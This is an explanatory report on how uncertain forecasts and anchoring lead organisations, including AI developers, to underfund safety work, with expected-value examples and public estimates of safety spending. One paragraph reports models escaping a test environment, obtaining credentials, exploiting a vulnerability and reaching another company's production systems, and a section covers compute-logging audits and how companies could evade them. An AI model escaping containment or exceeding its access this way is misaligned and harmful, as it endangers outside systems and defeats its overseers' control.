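# How uncertain forecasts and anchoring affect what organisations spend on safety

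## How a company decides what to spend on safety

A safety budget is the money, staff and equipment an organisation sets aside to prevent or limit harm. A chemical plant spends on pressure valves and inspections, for example, and a hospital spends on infection control. In most organisations, managers consider requests for safety spending in the same yearly budget round as new products and buildings, and choose among them partly on forecasts of what each will cost and what it will bring in or save. These forecasts are uncertain for any project, but they tend to be worse for safety work because much of the benefit is accidents that do not happen.

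AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable AI models, face the same choice. Staff and computing power used to test a model or study its faults are not available for the next product. The amounts spent are no longer trivial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has hundreds of people working on safeguards.

### From proposal to review

A project usually begins when a team writes a proposal that describes the work, its cost and the forecast return. Headquarters compares the proposal with competing ones, approves or rejects it, and checks during the year whether spending follows the plan.

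*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of the chief financial officers (CFOs) of 115 Western European companies. In the median company, headquarters received 20 investment proposals a year, and nearly all the CFOs said that proposals came with detailed financial forecasts. About 70 percent rated net present value (today's value of the money a project will bring in, minus its cost) as very or highly important for ranking proposals, and about the same share said so of internal rate of return (the yearly percentage a project earns on the money invested in it). About 64 percent gave that rating to the payback period, the time a project needs to earn back its cost. A project that only prevents losses brings in no cash, so its payback period can't be calculated until somebody estimates the loss it would prevent.

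Three other considerations scored higher than any of these calculations: headquarters' own strategic information (83 percent), its opinion of the manager asking (79 percent), and whether the company has the people and knowledge to carry out the project (79 percent). In *Presidential Address*, which compares recent CFO surveys with answers from two decades earlier, Graham (2022) notes that companies in many cases use net present value to justify a decision they have reached by other means. Where forecasts partly serve this purpose, improving them will change spending less than one might hope.

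On average, headquarters approved 78 percent of the proposals that reached it, but Hoang and colleagues suggest that division managers may submit only their most promising ideas, to protect their reputations. A safety proposal with a thin forecast can therefore be dropped before it reaches headquarters, without anyone recording a refusal. Nearly all the companies required headquarters to approve investments above a threshold (half a million euros in the median company), and 39 percent of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. A small safety request may therefore have an easier path than a large one if the person who wants it holds a budget. If the money has to come from a product manager, its small size helps less.

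CFOs do not simply believe the forecasts they receive. Only about a third considered them relatively reliable, and half said that they ran higher than the actual results. One common remedy is to inflate the hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return a company demands before it approves a project. This is a blunt tool, since it also penalises the manager who forecast honestly. (The survey has its limits as a guide to AI developers: it is old, it records what CFOs believe, and it concerns capital spending, while AI safety work goes mostly on salaries and computing time.)

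Once a project is funded, finance staff compare spending with the plan, typically every month or quarter, and managers can take money from a project that lags or add to one that needs more. ICAEW's *Post Completion Review*, a guideline from a British accountancy institute, describes a further check after the work is finished, when the company compares planned with actual costs and benefits and reviews the assumptions behind the approval. *An exploratory study of the post-audit practices of large UK organisations* describes this check as the stage that so many organisations ignore, and only 44 percent of the CFOs in the European survey rated such audits as important for keeping forecasts truthful. The check is difficult for a safety project because nobody can observe the accident that would have occurred without it.

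### The terms of a forecast

Savage (2002) tells a story about a drug company that sells an average of 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic a month and stocks 5,000. The boss needs an inventory cost for the budget and asks the product manager to forecast demand. The manager answers "5,000", which is the right average but gives the wrong cost. In slow months stock spoils, and in busy months the company loses sales or pays for a rush delivery. A month with exactly average demand has neither expense, so a budget based on it is too low.

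Six terms cover what can go wrong here and in a safety budget:

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The possible outcomes of an activity together with their probabilities | A train ride takes 30 minutes on eight days out of ten, 40 minutes on one day and 90 minutes on one |
| Expected value | The average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability | That ride takes 37 minutes on average |
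| Most likely value | The single outcome with the highest probability | That ride most often takes 30 minutes |
| Single-number estimate | A forecast given as one figure, with no statement of how far the truth may lie from it | "I'll be there in half an hour" |
| Anchor | A number seen earlier that pulls a later estimate or budget towards itself | A buyer who would have offered 340,000 dollars for a house sees an asking price of 400,000 and offers 380,000 |
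| Benefit-cost ratio | Expected benefit divided by cost | A 50 dollar draught excluder with an expected saving of 150 dollars in heating has a ratio of 3 |

The most likely value and the expected value are only seven minutes apart for the train, but for rare disasters they can be almost unrelated. Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that does 300,000 dollars of damage. The most likely loss this year is zero, but the expected loss is 300 dollars. Someone who considers only the most likely loss will therefore see no value in a smoke alarm.

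The single number that someone writes down therefore matters a good deal, and people often choose it without much care. INFORMS News (2006), a publication of the main professional society for operations research, describes spreadsheets that reduce demand, prices and costs each to one "average" or "base case" value, on the ground that this is the best estimate available. Fahringer, Hinton and colleagues, who write about project management, trace systematic errors to the same habit. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, planners often then vary the figure by about 10 percent either way, which still ties the whole analysis to one projection. Asking for a proper range does not solve the problem, because CFOs make their ranges too narrow. In Graham's illustration, a quarter of results fall below a level that the forecaster expected only a tenth to fall below. CFOs also told him that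 their plans are reliable for only two years ahead, which is a short time for research.

An anchor can distort the estimate itself or the budget that someone later bases on it. Last year's figure is the most likely anchor. Psychologists have found in experiments since the 1970s that people's estimates shift towards an anchor, even when the anchor is irrelevant to the question.

### Evaluations, safety research and incident response

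Evaluations test what a model can do and what it will do in practice. They produce information, such as a score or a report on whether the model can help with a cyberattack. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. A result like that has financial value only if it affects the developer's decisions. The developer may delay a release, add safeguards, or go ahead with better reason. If the tests find nothing alarming and the release proceeds as planned, the money spent on them can look wasted.

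Many developers have promised in published safety frameworks to test for dangerous abilities and to have safeguards ready. These promises can be too vague to budget for sensibly, because they don't specify the controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 6 percent for its containment measures, largely because its policy used phrases such as "implementing robust security controls" and left the details to be worked out before release.

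Safety research tries to develop new methods, or improve inadequate ones, for training a model to behave as its makers intend, understanding its internal workings, or detecting when it misbehaves. It produces techniques, tools and papers, but a fair number of projects fail. Its benefit depends on whether a method works and whether anyone adopts it, which may happen years later or at a rival company.

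Incident response means noticing that something has gone wrong, stopping it, repairing the damage and making a repeat less likely. *AIR* (2026) automates this sequence for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Each rule specifies when to run a check, what counts as an incident, and which actions will contain it and restore a safe state. After an incident, the system derives a new rule to guard against the next one. For companies, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists written procedures for each role, exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model, and tools that cut off an affected machine or return a model to an earlier safe version. It also warns that existing approaches to incident response do not fit the risks particular to the most advanced AI. Outsiders can see little of what developers have in place. For example, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*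 (2026) reports that the developer Cohere has a plan to identify, track and resolve incidents but provides no operational details.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of OpenAI's most capable models had broken out of what the company believed was an isolated test environment. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. The paper treats the episode more as a failure of containment than as a problem of what the models could do. Because the incident began inside an evaluation, a company that pays for more testing may also need to pay for more containment and response.

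Safety successes are harder to point to than failures, though there are exceptions. Anthropic, for example, reports that in late 2025 it disrupted the first reported espionage campaign that AI had orchestrated. But NHS England (2015) observes that most people think of safety as the absence of accidents, and by that standard a perfect year leaves nothing to record. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick described reliability as a "dynamic non-event", and *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026) uses his idea to explain that everyday work constantly prevents accidents. Weick, quoted in *Can safety be defined as reliability*, also says that people who see nothing happen assume reliability is easier than it is, and so give little reward to those who achieve it.

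Suppose a safety team halves a company's yearly risk of a serious incident, from 4 percent to 2 percent. The company would then expect 98 years in 100 to pass without a serious incident, instead of 96. A manager who watched for a decade could not reliably tell the difference.

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why most companies get so little from improvement methods that have worked dramatically well for a few. They attribute this to how a new programme interacts with the organisation around it, and very little to the method itself. Their evidence comes from process improvement in manufacturing, so applying it to AI safety teams is an assumption, though a plausible one.

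### An invented developer

Larkfield is an invented AI developer, and so are all the figures attached to it. It has 20 million dollars for the coming year that it has not yet committed. The product team wants all of it for a new feature and can forecast revenue from the sales of earlier ones. Four safety requests compete for the same money:

| Request | Amount | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
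| Monitoring pilot | 0.5 million dollars | A six-month trial, on a small part of the company's traffic, of software that flags suspicious actions by AI agents |
| Pre-release evaluation | 2 million dollars | Tests of the next model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before customers can use it |
| Early research project | 1.5 million dollars | A few researchers and computing time for a year, to try an unproven way of detecting when a model hides what it is doing |
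| Incident team | 3 million dollars a year | Staff on call, written procedures and regular exercises |

The four together cost 7 million dollars. If Larkfield approved all of them, 13 million would remain for a smaller or slower version of the feature.

### The claim and its two parts

This report tests the claim that single-number estimates and anchors lead companies to underfund small and early safety work. "Small" work costs little compared with rival projects, as the monitoring pilot does. "Early" work is work a company has to fund before anyone knows whether the danger is serious or the method works.

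That claim covers two different mistakes. The first is to estimate wrongly what an activity is worth. Larkfield's finance staff would do this if they wrote zero beside the incident team because the most likely year contains no serious incident. The second is to allocate money without following the estimate, even when it is correct. Larkfield could work out the team's expected value properly and then grant whatever the team got last year plus 5 percent. Better forecasting would not help in that case, because the company would ignore the forecast when setting the budget. Either mistake can occur alone. For example, a company can badly underestimate the value of its incident team and still fund it in full because a large customer's contract requires one.

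Single-number forecasts do not always bias a company against safety spending. A research team that reports only the result it hopes for will make its project look more valuable than it is, and a single number that equals the expected value may do no harm in a simple comparison of averages. A low safety budget is weak evidence for either mistake. The company may have correctly judged that a project was poor, or it may have forecast its own losses fairly accurately but left out the harm to other people.

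## Measuring what is already spent on safety

A company can't tell whether it spends too little on safety until it knows how much it spends now. This baseline for the new budget is easy to get wrong because safety work goes on in many departments. Suppose product engineers at Larkfield already spend about 1 million dollars' worth of their time each year dealing with incidents, and no budget line records it. The proposed incident team would cost 3 million dollars, but it would free those engineers for other work, so its net cost is closer to 2 million. Without a baseline, the finance staff would compare the team's benefits with the full 3 million.

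A baseline also lets the company check a year later whether it is doing more safety work or has only relabelled existing work as safety. But the figure can anchor the next budget.

### What to count and what to divide it by

A company can measure its safety work by the number of people who do it, the money spent on it, the computing it uses, or the papers it produces. People are the easiest for outsiders to count, because many describe their jobs online. A budget divides money, and a large part of that money goes to computing, which means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Papers show some of what the research produced but very little about what it cost.

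The company has to divide any of these counts by a total to get a safety share, and the choice of total can change the result a great deal. Suppose Larkfield spends 200 million dollars a year: 60 million on its 200 staff, 90 million on computing for research and development (R&D), and 50 million on computing that runs its models for customers. Its twelve full-time safety staff cost 3.6 million dollars and use 2.7 million dollars' worth of R&D computing.

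| What Larkfield counts | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 safety staff | 200 staff | 6 percent |
| 2.7 million dollars of safety computing | 90 million dollars of R&D computing | 3 percent |
| 2.7 million dollars of safety computing | 140 million dollars of all computing | 1.9 percent |
| 6.3 million dollars of safety pay and computing | 200 million dollars of all spending | 3.2 percent |

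All four shares are correct. Larkfield's press office would probably quote the first and a critic the third.

How Larkfield counts work that serves both safety and the product can change the share about as much. Suppose it spends another 4.5 million dollars of R&D computing on training its model to follow instructions more reliably. Customers want this, and it also makes the model less likely to cause damage. The safety share of R&D computing stays at 3 percent if Larkfield counts none of this work as safety, but rises to 5.5 percent if it counts half and to 8 percent if it counts all of it.

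### The public figures

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It published the estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to see how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing.

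Safety in this estimate includes alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Since the total covers R&D computing, it probably excludes software that screens customers' requests for misuse. Larkfield's monitoring pilot would probably fall outside it too. Some research improves safety and capability (what a model can do) equally. Anthropic counted that research as capability work and therefore calls its figures conservative, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

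One week is a short sample. If a big training run had started on 14 July, it would have lowered the safety share even if no safety project was cut. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research may need less computing than training a frontier model, so a small share doesn't prove neglect. Anthropic sorted its own work into the two categories, but it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measurements like this one.

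Anthropic also reported that safety took about 12 percent of a smaller total, the computing used in research that AI carries out itself. Some news reports muddled the two figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which leaves out the two totals the percentages refer to and describes the work too narrowly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) mistook the 12 percent for the share of R&D computing that AI-driven research used.

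The best-known count of safety staff comes from outside the companies. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose article appeared in Mint in March 2026, asked the developers for their staff numbers and got none. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people it estimated the four employ.

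Glass.ai tried to count generously, including some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. But it will have missed employees whose public profiles don't mention their safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low, but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the true number, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

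Anthropic's objection has some merit, and its statement elsewhere that hundreds of its people work on safeguards fits better with a higher count. But outsiders can't check the objection without the numbers the company withheld. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the four developers' safety staff, the share would be below 7 percent.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counted publications instead. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had an AI model judge from each title whether it was about safety. Over the years, safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggests one innocent explanation, that the people who build its products may have begun to publish more.

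When Finke posted the analysis on a forum, readers found more serious problems. Many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed, so Anthropic's share came out too low. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which also lowers its share. The most damaging objection was that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the count overstates safety's share of all research. Finke also concedes that the method gives every item equal weight, so a short blog post counts as much as a paper that took a team a year. The introduction to the forum version calls the analysis an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the real question, which seems fair.

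| Measure and result | Total | Period | Who counted | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety computing, about 6 percent | Anthropic's computing for AI R&D | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | One week only, and the company sorted its own work |
| Safety computing, about 12 percent | Anthropic's computing for R&D carried out by AI | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | The same, on a smaller total |
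| Safety staff, about 3.4 percent (373 people) | More than 11,000 employees at four developers | Published March 2026 | Glass.ai, for the column in Mint | Infers people's work from public profiles |
| Safety publications, with a falling share at Anthropic and a rising one at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 378 blog posts and papers | Up to 2025, from 2016, 2021 or 2023 depending on the company | Finke | Developers publish little of their capability research |

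The table doesn't show that Anthropic, at 6 percent, does better than the four developers together, at 3.4 percent. Anthropic's figure is a share of computing and the combined figure is a share of staff, and a company can be high on one and low on the other. Anthropic is also one of the four, and employs almost a third of the 373 people in the staff count. The definitions differ too, because Glass.ai included people who work on security or on preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. Ranking two developers would require measuring the same kind of work as a share of the same kind of total over the same weeks.

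### Why a headcount can mislead

Staff are not the largest expense for most of the companies in these counts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, broke down the spending of three developers for which it found enough data. The percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Developer and period | R&D computing | Computing to serve customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
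| Anthropic, 2025 | 42 percent | 28 percent | 30 percent, including other costs | Included under staff |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 45 percent | 12 percent | 15 percent | 27 percent |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 59 percent | 3 percent | 23 percent | 15 percent |

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about three times as much on R&D computing as on staff. Z.ai, also Chinese, spent about two and a half times as much. Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on R&D computing and 2.9 billion on staff and all other non-computing costs.

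The figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they had to publish before selling shares to the public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic are less reliable because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's own projections, and it describes them as somewhat speculative. Better figures should now be possible, since thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* mentions that the company has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the American regulator before listing its shares.

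Suppose a developer divides its spending as MiniMax did, and 5 percent of its staff, who earn average pay, work on safety. If they also get 5 percent of the R&D computing, safety takes 3 percent of the company's total spending. If they get only 1 percent of the computing, safety takes 1.2 percent. A headcount would give 5 percent in both cases.

Teams within AI companies compete for chips, and even very senior people lose. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google paid 2.7 billion dollars to bring back in 2024. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. A safety team could presumably lose computing in the same way while its headcount stayed the same.

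A baseline should record computing in hours as well as in dollars, because prices change. The same article reports that the cost of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year. After that rise, a safety team with an unchanged budget could rent these chips for only about five-eighths as many hours.

Headcounts will also become less informative as AI does more of the research. According to Infobae, Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at once on its internal platform, and none of them would appear in a count of employees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, roughly the part that pays for chips and other equipment instead of people. If that share keeps growing, a company could double its safety staff and still devote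 a smaller part of its research budget to safety.

### Logging and auditing the use of computing

Another advantage of measuring computing is that chips leave records. Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could keep such records and how an outsider could check them. The records are meant for verifying a slowdown in AI development, in which companies would move computing away from capability research. A company could use much the same records to measure its safety spending.

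The company would first log every job that runs on its chips and how many GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). For a research job, the log would also include the owner, chip type, code and data, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. These links would help a reviewer trace work that an agent launched on its own.

Next, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more computation than an hour on an old one. Human reviewers and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle, such as spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

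Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures. Capability research takes 64 percent of computing, serving customers takes 19 percent, and 7 percent is idle. Classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, and research with little effect on capabilities takes another 4 percent. The remaining 2 percent is customer use that later feeds into training. If all the research outside the capability category is safety research, safety takes 4 percent of all computing, or 8 percent with the misuse classifiers included. Safety research is about 6 percent of research computing alone, which is the measure Anthropic used.

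The company would then publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capability category. It would choose these projects at random, favouring those that used more computing. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosure where false statements carry a penalty, and eventually in their financial reports.

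They do not think the basic version of this method would work if a company tried to get around it. A developer could, for instance, run capability research on computers outside the company or record it under the wrong category. They argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat.

Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on what is being measured. If it means 6 percent of all computing, it would be enough for Dean and Larsen's purpose, because in their example a slowdown cuts capability work from about two thirds of the computing to a fifth. But it would be too imprecise to check a safety share of 4 percent, since the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. A company that keeps the log only for its own planning has less reason to cheat and might do better than 6 percent, at least until managers begin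 to judge teams by their safety share.

The sorting is open to dispute. Dean and Larsen count computing as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, because companies might redescribe their projects to escape a limit. They say the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use their remaining computing to improve safety. They suggest that dropping the exemption for narrow safety work could make the rule easier to apply if the boundary proves too hard to judge.

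Anthropic's reply to the Glass.ai count implies a broader definition of safety work. If safety is part of what every key team does, much ordinary product work could arguably count as safety work. Larkfield's instruction-following project would be capability work under Dean and Larsen's rule, but Larkfield could call it safety work under the broader definition.

It makes sense for someone trying to slow AI development to count doubtful work as capability work. A company that used this rule for its budget would understate its safety work and might pay for something it already has. The broader view, however, can make a company look well protected when it has mostly been improving its product. Larkfield could avoid both errors by giving shared work its own category in the log. It would then report that safety takes 3 percent of R&D computing on the narrow count and 8 percent with shared work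 included, and list the engineers' $1 million of incident work separately.

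## Estimating what a safety activity is worth

Larkfield's baseline shows what the company spends on safety now. To judge the new requests, it also needs an estimate of what each would prevent. The expected benefit of a safety activity is the sum, over all the incidents it might prevent, of the fall in probability times the loss avoided:

expected benefit = (fall in probability of incident A × loss from incident A) + (fall in probability of incident B × loss from incident B) + ...

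The safety team in the earlier example cut the yearly risk of a serious incident from 4 percent to 2 percent. If such an incident costs 50 million dollars, the team's expected benefit is 2 percent of 50 million, or 1 million dollars a year. The formula also covers work that makes incidents smaller instead of rarer. Such work makes a large incident less likely and a small one more likely, so the added expected cost of the small one is subtracted from the benefit.

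### The inputs and their usual errors

Someone first has to list the incidents. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), written for the computer centres of American federal agencies, says that no team is likely to think of every harmful event. It recommends going through the agency's data files or applications one by one, since their number is finite. Larkfield could do the same with its models and the tools they can use. The usual error is to leave an incident out, which has the same effect on the sum as giving it a probability of zero.

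The company then estimates the probability of each incident if it does nothing new. For frequent incidents it can use its own log. For rare ones it needs other companies' experience and a good deal of judgement. In the guideline's example of narrowing down such a judgement, between 100 and 1,000 people may know an easy way to divert payment checks to another address without detection. This fraud should happen much more often than once in 30 years and probably much less often than once in ten days. That leaves once in three years or once in 100 days, and the choice depends partly on how many people know the method. The usual error is to treat an incident as impossible because it hasn't happened yet. A company with a 5 percent yearly risk has a 60 percent chance of going a decade without an incident.

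The hardest input to find is often how much the activity lowers the probability, and the best source is a controlled trial. *Business Case for Safety and Health*, a page from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, cites a study of randomised inspections in California. Over the following four years, inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injury claims and 26 percent lower compensation costs than similar workplaces without an inspection. Without a trial, organisations can easily overestimate a safeguard's effect by assuming that it stops everything it is aimed at.

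Another common error is to count the same prevented incident twice. In a worked example from the National Bureau of Standards, one safeguard on its own saves 24,000 dollars a year and another saves 25,000, but an agency that already has the second saves only 6,000 more by adding the first. Larkfield's monitoring pilot and its incident team would overlap too, since both would stop some of the same misbehaving agents.

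The last input is the loss, which the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* calculates by multiplying the value of an asset by the share of it that an incident would compromise. Rich (2010), in *FireStarter*, accepts this kind of calculation for lost laptops but calls it worthless for most of information security, because he says nobody can measure what information is worth. Companies also tend to overlook indirect losses such as missed sales, which can be large. ENR's *Safety Is Good Business, But How Do You Prove It?* reports on construction research in which the ratio of revenue to assets fell by 2 percent three quarters after a worker's death, or about $20 million less revenue for the median contractor in the sample.

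Harm to other people needs a separate line in the estimate, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If Larkfield is worth 400 million dollars and causes a billion dollars of damage, its customers, creditors and others bear the remaining 600 million. Courts can make the company pay for some of the harm it caused. *How Much Is Enough?* by Soo Hoo cites a 1947 American case in which the judge called an injurer negligent if precautions would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its gravity. This test applies the expected-benefit formula to a single incident, using the victim's loss.

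### The monitoring pilot

Suppose Larkfield's staff replace their 0.5 million dollar request with a larger monitoring pilot that would cost 2 million dollars and cover most of the company's traffic for a year. They estimate the pilot would lower the chance of an incident costing 20 million dollars from 15 percent to 6 percent, and the chance of one costing 1 billion dollars from 2 percent to 1 percent. Assuming the two incidents never happen in the same year, the possible benefits are as follows.

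| Outcome | Probability | Loss avoided | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot prevents nothing | 90 percent | 0 | 0 |
| It prevents the smaller incident | 9 percent | 20 million dollars | 1.8 million dollars |
| It prevents the larger incident | 1 percent | 1 billion dollars | 10 million dollars |
| All outcomes | 100 percent | | 11.8 million dollars |

The pilot's expected benefit is 5.9 times its cost. The product team's feature costs 20 million dollars and is expected to return 30 million, a ratio of 1.5. Per dollar spent, the pilot is worth almost four times as much.

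The pilot's most likely benefit, however, is zero. If each team reports its most likely value, and the feature's most likely return is 30 million dollars, the finance staff will see a ratio of 0 for the pilot against 1.5 for the feature and turn the pilot down, even though both teams reported honestly. A forecast of zero would be right nine times out of ten, so a company that checks its forecasts against results could go years without noticing the mistake.

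### Three faults in a single number

Reporting the most likely value does little harm when the possible outcomes are spread fairly evenly around it, as they may be for a feature with a known market. But the benefit of safety work is usually skewed, with little or none in most years and an enormous benefit once in a long while.

An analyst who avoids this fault can still round small probabilities to zero. Suppose Larkfield's finance staff list all three outcomes but strike out anything below 5 percent as too unlikely to plan for. This removes the 1 percent outcome, which accounted for 10 million of the pilot's 11.8 million dollars in expected benefit. The expected benefit drops to 1.8 million dollars and the ratio to 0.9, so the pilot still ranks below the feature.

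Even a correct average can mislead when used in a nonlinear calculation, where equal changes in the input don't produce equal changes in the result. Savage (2000) named this error in *The Flaw of Averages*, and the mathematics behind it is Jensen's inequality. As Savage explains in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, the average result of such a calculation is not the result for average inputs. When a loss grows faster and faster as its cause grows, the average loss is higher than the loss under average conditions.

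A drug company that stocks a perishable antibiotic makes this mistake if it estimates its costs from average demand. O'Reilly's *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a chapter of Savage's book on the subject, puts the cost at 50 dollars for each unit that spoils and 150 dollars for each missing unit that the company has to fly in. Suppose the company stocks five units, and demand is equally likely to be four or six. It pays 50 dollars when demand is four and 150 dollars when demand is six, so its average cost is 100 dollars, even though the cost at the average demand of five is zero.

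Larkfield's pilot could have the same problem. Suppose the reviewers can check 100 alerts a day, and the software raises 100 a day on average. A calculation using the average would show them checking every alert. But if the software raises 60 alerts on half the days and 140 on the other half, and the reviewers don't use the quieter days to check the backlog, they miss 40 alerts on every busy day, and an attack may well be the reason a day is busy.

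Floods are an extreme case, because the damage stays small until the water passes the top of the dike. In 1997, officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, based their plans on a forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet. According to *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002), that figure was an average. The river rose above 50 feet, and the flood caused $2 billion in damage and forced 50,000 people from their homes.

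Schedules go wrong in a similar way because, as *Flaw of Averages Trilogy* points out, a project is not done until its last task is done. If a model's release has to wait for three independent evaluations, each with an even chance of finishing within a month, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 8.

The expected-benefit formula can have the flaw too, because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose Larkfield doesn't know how capable its next model will be. If the model is weak, a safeguard would lower the chance of an incident by 1 percentage point, and the incident would cost 100 million dollars. If the model is strong, the safeguard would lower the chance by 3 percentage points, and the incident would cost 500 million. The benefit is 1 million dollars in the first case and 15 million in the second, or 8 million on average if both are equally likely. But an analyst who multiplies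 the average reduction (2 percentage points) by the average loss (300 million) gets only 6 million.

A single number is still good enough for many decisions. Larkfield can add up the expected costs of its requests and get the right expected total. According to eight2late's *The Flaw of Averages* (2010), a review of Savage's book, averages of independent tasks add up correctly and only the shape of the uncertainty changes. If a company knows the true expected value of each project and can bear the loss when one goes badly, it loses nothing by comparing projects on that number alone.

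Savage writes that officials in Orange County, California, relied on a single average forecast of interest rates in 1994, although the known range of rates would have shown a 5 percent chance of losing 1 billion dollars or more. The county lost that much and became insolvent. A billion-dollar loss would probably make Larkfield insolvent too, so its managers need to see the 1 percent alongside the 11.8 million.

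### How well executives state ranges

*Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, measures how much too narrow CFOs' forecast ranges are. The study collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from finance executives, most of them CFOs, between June 2001 and March 2011. Each executive predicted the coming year's return, then gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80 percent of the time, but it did so 36.3 percent of the time.

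The CFOs' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. Historically, the middle 80 percent of one-year returns had spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4 percent of the CFOs gave a range wider than that. They widened their ranges in turbulent times, but not nearly enough. In the more volatile half of the quarters, the actual return fell within their range 23 percent of the time.

The study has some weaknesses. Usually only 5 to 8 percent of the executives who received a survey answered it. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to only 40 tests, and the decade included two market crashes. But even in the calm stretch from mid-2003 to late 2006, only 59 percent of the returns fell inside the executives' ranges.

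CFOs also seem to give ranges that are too narrow for their own companies' projects. In one survey, Ben-David and colleagues asked them for a range for the return on their company's investments that year. The answers implied a volatility (roughly, the typical distance of a result from the average) of 5.3 percent. As a rough benchmark, the return on invested capital at listed American companies had a volatility of 36.5 percent. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ones for their own projects. Their companies tended to invest more, although the study can't show that overconfidence was the cause.

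Even an honest 80 percent range can be useless for safety work. Larkfield's pilot has a 90 percent chance of no benefit, so the low and high ends of its range are both zero. A proposal form with a field for this range would show "zero to zero" for a project worth 11.8 million dollars. The form should have separate fields for the largest plausible benefit and its probability.

### Annual loss expectancy and returns on workplace safety

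Computer security practitioners have used expected values for decades. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) had a section on annual loss expectancy (ALE), the loss from one incident times the number of incidents expected in a year. If a data theft would cost $1 million and is expected once every 30 years, the ALE is about $33,000. A safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the ALE by more than its annual cost.

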